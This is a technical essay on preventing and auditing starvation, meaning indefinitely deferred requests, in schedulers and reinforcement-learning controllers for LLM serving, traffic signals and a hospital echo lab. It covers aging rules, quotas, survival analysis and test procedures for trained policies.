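*Autellix* (2025) schedules programs that each make many requests. It warns that promoting requests on a simple time trigger lets long programs interrupt short ones again, which undoes the scheduling policy. It therefore promotes a request when the ratio of its program's total waiting time to total service time passes a threshold. With a threshold of 2, a program that has used 10 seconds of service qualifies after waiting 20 seconds, and one that has used 10 minutes qualifies after 20 minutes. *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving* (2026) also keeps a running score for each program and gives higher priority to the next request from a program that has waited more than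 others.

Some systems may not need such limits. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) tested four schedulers at about 99% of capacity, with one long request for every nine short ones, and found no starvation under any, even when short requests always went first. Below capacity, the backlog clears from time to time and the long requests can run. But the paper counts starvation only if later long requests do systematically worse than earlier ones, so it could miss a single very long wait. The result also doesn't apply to a machine like Theta, where a large job needs thousands of nodes at once.

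### What the limits cost

Changing the order of requests needn't reduce throughput. Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *Quota-Based Aging for Prediction-Guided Scheduling in LLM Serving*, measured almost the same throughput under four policies with very different waits. Throughput falls when serving a request requires switching or accumulating free capacity. Serving the side-road driver takes three steps of green from the main road. In the 4,000-node example, the reservation wastes up to 18,000 node-hours if no other job fits the gap. MARS also used less of the machine when it left nodes idle to reduce waits.

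Other people may wait longer even if throughput doesn't fall. In Sundaresan's simulations with widely varying request lengths, the median short request took 8.2 seconds with no trigger, 13.4 with the default trigger and 20.6 when requests were served in order of arrival. When lengths varied less, short requests took slightly longer with the default trigger (11.1 seconds) than in order of arrival (10.7 seconds).

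A sudden surge causes a different problem. People who arrive together reach the trigger at the same time, and the agent cannot make any choices until the program has served them all. Zhang, Che and colleagues tested this with request records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The table gives waits in seconds.

| Policy | Average | 99th percentile, short requests | 99th percentile, long requests |
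|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 0.179 | 0.771 | 0.766 |
| Short requests first | 0.123 | 0.285 | 2.097 |
| Short first, but promote every overdue long request | 0.178 | 0.970 | 0.491 |
| Short first, but promote one overdue long request per five short ones | 0.146 | 0.565 | 1.446 |

Promoting every overdue request cancelled almost all of the improvement in the average. The quota in the last row kept 59% of the improvement, but long requests waited much longer than under unlimited promotion.

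A quota also has to keep up with arrivals. In the study's artificial traffic, 15% of requests were long, or one for every 5.7 short ones. If short requests never stop coming, one promotion per five short requests is just enough, while one per ten would let the overdue queue grow. This fits the finding that the 99th percentile wait was lowest at about one promotion per four short requests and rose when promotions were less frequent.

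An agent can prevent some of the rush by serving a few people early, if its state shows how many are close to the trigger. It should also train with the rule switched on, so that it learns the effects of forced decisions. The growing penalty should stay in the reward, because with only a flat one, the agent at the junction would make every lone driver wait the maximum time the rule allows.

### When the limits can't all be met

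Suppose nobody at the junction may wait more than 60 steps, and one driver reaches the side road every 200 steps. The main road has no spare capacity, so each forced change of the lights permanently adds three drivers to its queue. After 17 changes the queue has 61 drivers, and each of them waits 61 steps. No order of service can then keep everyone within the limit, so the junction needs more capacity or less traffic.

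When not every request can meet its target, the designer should decide in advance which ones will wait too long. Adnan and colleagues describe 10 requests that take 6 seconds each and 60 that take 0.1 seconds each, all with a target of 9 seconds. Starting with the long requests meets only one target. Cascade starts with the short ones, which meets 60 targets but makes all 10 long requests late.

Cascade never drops a late request, but it serves late requests after those that can still meet their targets, starting with the least late. During a long overload, the most overdue request could wait indefinitely, much as it could with a single penalty at a threshold. Adnan and colleagues describe traffic that alternates between ten busy minutes and ten quiet ones, which gives the backlog time to clear. If quiet periods are rare, the designer can reserve every sixth turn for the request that has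 waited longest. A request with k earlier arrivals ahead of it then waits at most 6(k + 1) turns, however many requests arrive later.

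## Test a trained agent for hidden deferral

Someone who didn't build the agent can run this audit without knowing how its neural network works. They need the trained policy that will run in practice, a simulator, and the record described earlier, with one entry per person. Each entry should also give the person's queue and group.

### The numbers to ask for

The auditor should ask for five results, first for the whole system and then for each queue and group:

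- the longest wait, including waits that haven't ended
- the 95th and 99th percentile waits
- the elapsed wait of everyone still waiting at the end of the run
- the number of people who left without service, and how long they had waited
- the number whom the simulator removed or never let in

Suppose a service has handled 1,000 people, whose waits were spread evenly between 0 and 40 seconds, and one more person is still waiting after three hours.

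| Measure | The 1,000 people served | With the person still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20 s | 30.8 s |
| 99th percentile | 39.6 s | 39.6 s |
| 99.9th percentile | 40.0 s | 40.0 s |
| Longest wait | 40 s | 10,800 s, and rising |

An average wait of 30.8 seconds wouldn't seem worrying, and the average would be the same if everyone had instead waited 11 seconds longer. The 99th percentile doesn't depend on how long the ten longest waits are. The problem shows up only in the longest wait and the list of people still waiting.

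Even the average can be useful if it is calculated separately for each queue. If 990 of these people were on the main road and 11 were on the side road, including the one who is stuck, the average wait would be 20 seconds on the main road and 1,000 seconds on the side road.

The maximum has to be taken over waiting times. *SelectLight* (2026), which chooses between signal plans, scores each plan partly by the peak sum of squared queue lengths. A driver alone in a queue adds 1 to that sum whether they have waited a minute or an hour.

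### Waits that haven't ended

A run always stops with some people still waiting. Leaving them out makes the average wait too low, because long waits are the most likely to be unfinished. Counting their elapsed waits as final also makes it too low, because those waits would have continued.

For example, five drivers reach a side road. Three get through after 10, 20 and 40 seconds. When the run stops, the other two have been waiting for 30 and 100 seconds. The average wait is 23 seconds for the three who got through, and 40 seconds for all five if the two unfinished waits count as final.

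*Survival analysis* handles this better. Medical researchers use it when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It treats an unfinished wait of 30 seconds as a wait of at least 30 seconds. At each wait length at which someone was served, the usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the estimated share of people still waiting by 1 − d/n, where n is the number known to have waited at least that long and d is the number served at that point.

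| Wait | n | d | Estimated share who wait longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 5 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 20 s | 4 | 1 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 40 s | 2 | 1 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |

The driver with the unfinished 30-second wait counts towards n at 10 and 20 seconds but not at 40. An estimated 30% of drivers wait more than 40 seconds. Leaving out the unfinished waits would give 0%, and treating them as finished would give 20%. The area under the estimated curve gives an average of 48 seconds, counting at most the first 100 seconds of each wait. The data can't give a full average because the longest wait was unfinished.

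The method assumes that people with unfinished waits have the same prospects as others who have waited as long. A single estimate for the whole junction would treat the side-road driver as having the same prospects as a main-road driver, so each queue needs its own estimate.

If the auditor treats the waits of people who give up as unfinished, the result estimates how long people would wait if nobody ever left. It is clearer to report, for each elapsed time, the share of people who have been served, the share who have left and the share still waiting.

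### What traffic benchmarks report

Most traffic-signal studies don't report these numbers. *GPLight+* (2025) calls average travel time the most common measure. It defines travel time as the time between entering and leaving the network, so a car that never leaves has no travel time.

*LibSignal* (Mei, Lei and colleagues, 2022) compared three conventional and seven learned controllers on average travel time, average queue length, average delay and throughput. *OracleTSC* (2026) still uses the same four measures. None of them is a longest wait or a percentile. *LibSignal* calculates delay from how far average speed falls below the speed limit, so its delay measure isn't a time.

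Some of the results for a single junction, simulated in SUMO, illustrate the problem with unfinished trips. MAPG and PressLight are learned controllers.

| Controller | Average travel time | Trips finished |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed times, 10 s per phase | 533 s | 848 |
| Fixed times, 30 s per phase | 271 s | 1,546 |
| MAPG | 235 s | 655 |
| PressLight | 98 s | 1,969 |

MAPG had a lower average travel time than either fixed-time plan but finished the fewest trips. PressLight finished 1,314 more, so at least that many of the vehicles left unfinished under MAPG could have finished. Mei and colleagues don't say whether unfinished trips count towards the average, but the run stops after an hour, so the average omits some of their travel time either way. Training stopped after 200 rounds, which was too early for MAPG, so the table isn't a fair test of that method. It does show why an auditor needs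 the number of unfinished trips alongside any average travel time.

Throughput alone isn't enough to detect hidden deferral either. On a grid of 16 junctions in the CityFlow simulator, nine of the ten controllers finished exactly 1,473 trips, but their average travel times ranged from 134 to 228 seconds.

Ault and Sharon report average delay, trip time, wait and queue length. They found that, in all but one case, the controller that did better on one of these measures also did better on the others. But all four are averages, so they can agree even when a controller leaves a few vehicles waiting a long time. Their toolkit already gives the longest current wait in each lane, so reporting it would take little extra work.

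*When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026) averages the vehicles' waits at each step, then averages those values over the run. If each step's average covers all the vehicles present, it includes those that haven't finished their trips. At step 100 of the side-road example, the 11 drivers present have waited 14.1 steps on average, compared with 5.5 without the side-road driver. But with 1,000 other cars in the network, that driver would raise the average by only about 0.1 steps.

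Other studies do look at how waits differ between drivers. *A Hierarchical Signal Coordination and Control System* (2025) reports travel time separately for the two directions of a main corridor and for all other traffic, which would reveal a controller that favours the corridor. *FairSCOSCA* lists a 2020 method that measures fairness by the longest delay of any vehicle and a 2023 method that uses the variation in waiting times.

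*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* gives an average and two measures of long waits for 18 simulated junctions in Colorado Springs. Its learned controllers use self-driving cars instead of traffic lights. These cars decide whether to stop or go, and the human drivers behind them follow. The table gives results with 40% self-driving cars. Starvation again means an average wait above 60 seconds on one approach.

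| Controller | Average wait | 99th percentile | Longest starvation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights, no self-driving cars | 7.09 s | 135 s | 500 s |
| Earlier learned controller | 6.42 s | 151 s | 437 s |
| New controller, penalized for uneven queues | 5.69 s | 107 s | 243 s |
| New controller with rerouting | 5.85 s | 126 s | 281 s |

The earlier learned controller had a lower average wait than the traffic lights but a higher 99th-percentile wait. Rerouting self-driving cars raised the average wait by 3% but the longest starvation by 16%. The 500 seconds for the traffic lights is the length of the whole measurement period, so the true figure could be much higher.

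### An echo lab that judged its agent on a different measure

In *Rule-based and reinforcement-learning policies for resource allocation in a pediatric echo lab*, Sun, Tierney and colleagues trained an agent to assign children's and fetal heart scans to rooms and staff. They built the simulator from one week of records at a Stanford hospital. The reward subtracts 4 points per minute for each waiting on-time patient and 2 for each late one, but the paper reports its results as average waiting times, counting the waits of on-time patients double.

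Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the agent on a quantity it wasn't trained to optimize. They attribute this to the reward counting patients instead of individual waiting times. That probably explains little of the mismatch, because a charge per patient per minute adds up to total waiting time, and 4 to 2 is the same ratio as 2 to 1. The larger differences are the discount factor and the penalties for idle staff and for patients still present after closing time.

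The agent makes a decision every minute with γ = 0.99. The reward includes a penalty of 50 if anyone is still in the lab at 7 p.m., but discounting reduces this to about 0.7 at noon, less than the penalty for one late patient waiting one more minute. Sun and colleagues also give discounting as one reason end-of-day penalties had little influence on earlier decisions.

The agent's average wait was similar to that of the best fixed rules. The average did not show that the agent built up higher penalties after 5 p.m. and had relatively long waits on days when some staff were away.

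The results for each group also show that fetal patients waited several minutes longer on average than the others under every policy, even when the lab reserved a room and a sonographer for them. Only one of the seven rooms can be used for fetal scans, so this gap probably comes more from limited capacity than from the agent.

The simulator also treats anyone who arrives after 5 p.m. as a no-show. These patients add no waiting time, and the program doesn't label them separately from other no-shows, so an auditor would have to count them from their arrival times.

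### Put one person in a quiet queue

The first active test recreates the side-road example. The auditor fills the main road to capacity, adds one driver to the side road and sends no one after them, because a second arrival could prompt the agent to act and hide the last packet problem. The auditor then measures how long that driver takes to get through, and repeats the test for every approach and pedestrian crossing, at several levels of traffic and with different random arrivals.

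The test is more informative when run twice, first with any fixed limits on and then with them off. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, the green phases follow a set order and none lasts more than 60 seconds, so every road in the sequence gets a turn whatever the agent has learned. The first run tests the system that drivers will use, and the second shows whether the agent would leave someone waiting if the limits failed.

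### Run far past the training length

If training runs lasted 1,000 steps, the auditor can run the agent without restarts for 10,000 steps and then for 20,000, and compare the longest wait in each run. In a healthy queue, the longest wait grows slowly with run length. If waits average 20 seconds and follow an exponential distribution, as in some simple queues, the longest of 1,000 waits is about 150 seconds and the longest of 2,000 is about 164. If someone is stuck, doubling the run length roughly doubles the longest wait.

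### Change only the elapsed wait

The auditor can also pause the simulation, change one person's elapsed wait and check whether the agent's action changes. This is a form of *metamorphic testing*, which checks how a program's output changes when its input changes. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) adapts the idea to trained agents. The auditor doesn't have to know the right action for any particular wait. If the agent changes the lights for a driver who has waited 34 steps, it should also change them when the wait is 60 or 5,000 steps and everything else is the same.

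The shortest wait at which the action changes is useful to report. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019) uses the term *counterfactual state* for a minimally changed state in which the agent picks a different action.

If changing the length of the wait never changes the agent's action, the agent may not receive the wait as an input. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) includes an agent that plays Space Invaders but cannot see its own laser cannon. Two methods altered the game screen to get the opposite action from the agent. In the published examples, neither method moved the cannon.

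A related test makes the situation easier and checks that the agent does no worse. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing trained policies, looks for cases where a policy succeeds at a hard task but fails at an easier version. In a pole-balancing task, it found more than 100 such cases by starting the pole closer to upright. At the junction, serving the side road delays fewer cars when the main road has less traffic. If an agent serves a side-road driver after 94 steps with 30 cars on the main road, it should not take longer with 10.

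A recurrent network may have no elapsed-wait input to change, so the auditor has to vary the driver's arrival time instead, as described earlier.

### Compare with first come, first served

The auditor next runs the same arrivals under a rule that always serves the person who has waited longest, and subtracts each person's wait under the rule from their wait under the agent. The average wait may be shorter under the agent even though a few people wait hours longer. The rule is only a reference, because it can be a poor policy when switching between people takes a long time, as it was for lifts.

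Sun and colleagues also compared individual decisions. They ran a rule that took on-time patients first, then late ones, then early ones, with the longest wait first in each group. They then gave the agent the same states and compared its choices with the rule's. The choices matched on more than 80% of days. On the other days, the agent tended to hold back late patients between 10:30 a.m. and 3:30 p.m., apparently to keep capacity for patients who came on time. At 12:52 p.m. on one day, the rule took two late patients and the agent took one. The agent's state contains only the number of patients in each group, so its choice couldn't depend on whether the other patient had waited five minutes or an hour.

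The states in that comparison all came from running the rule, so they may not include the long waits that the agent would cause. The auditor should also take states from the agent's own runs and record whom the rule would have served in each. The auditor can then measure deferral directly by counting how many times in a row the agent passed over that person.

### From symptom to cause

The table lists the most likely cause of each result and a way to check it.

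| Symptom | Probable cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A lone person never gets served | Flat penalty, charge only at service, or low discount factor | Compare 1/(1 − γ) with the cost to everyone else |
| The agent stops serving some people near the end of a run | Fixed training length | Move the end and see whether the behaviour moves with it |
| Changing the elapsed wait never changes the action | Wait missing from the state, or flat penalty | Read the list of inputs, then the reward |
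| The agent responds to moderate waits but not to very long ones | Capped counter or penalty, or too few long waits in training | Train with some people who have already waited a long time |
| Most people get served just before a deadline, but those who miss it wait far longer | Single penalty at the deadline | Check whether the penalty keeps growing afterwards |
| Lone people nearly always wait the maximum allowed | Flat penalty, with a fixed limit doing all the work | Repeat with the limit off |
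| One group waits much longer than the rest | Unequal weights in the reward, or too little capacity | See whether the gap remains under first come, first served |
| Large jobs wait while small ones keep starting | No way to reserve capacity | Reserve capacity for the oldest job and repeat |
| Waits are short but many people leave | Departure charge too low | Compare the charge with the wait those people had left |
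| No recorded wait exceeds a round number | A counter limit, such as SUMO's 100-second memory | Recalculate the waits from arrival times |
| People served, departed, removed and still waiting don't add up to arrivals | People missing from the record | Trace the missing entries one by one |

Several causes can produce the same symptom. To confirm one, the designer has to change that decision alone, retrain and repeat the test.

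### What the tests cannot show

Passing the tests doesn't prove that starvation is impossible. If 300 lone drivers all get through in time, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a 1% rate would produce no failures in 300 independent tries about 5% of the time. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 tries without a failure. Even then, the result holds only for the kinds of traffic the auditor simulated.

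The results also apply only to the policy tested. Sun and colleagues trained their agent once and tested it on 365 simulated days, which measures how much results vary between days but not between training runs. Ault and Sharon report the best training episode for each method. For one learned controller in Ingolstadt, that was episode 64, with an average delay of 78 seconds. Training later became unstable, and the delay ended above 200 seconds. The auditor should therefore test the exact version that will be deployed, and retest after any retraining.

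The people responsible for the service have to decide how long a wait is too long, because no test can determine that. They have to set the limit before they see the test results, or they may be tempted to choose one that the agent already meets. Once the agent is in use, the operator can keep a live list of everyone waiting and alert staff whenever a wait exceeds the longest one seen in testing.
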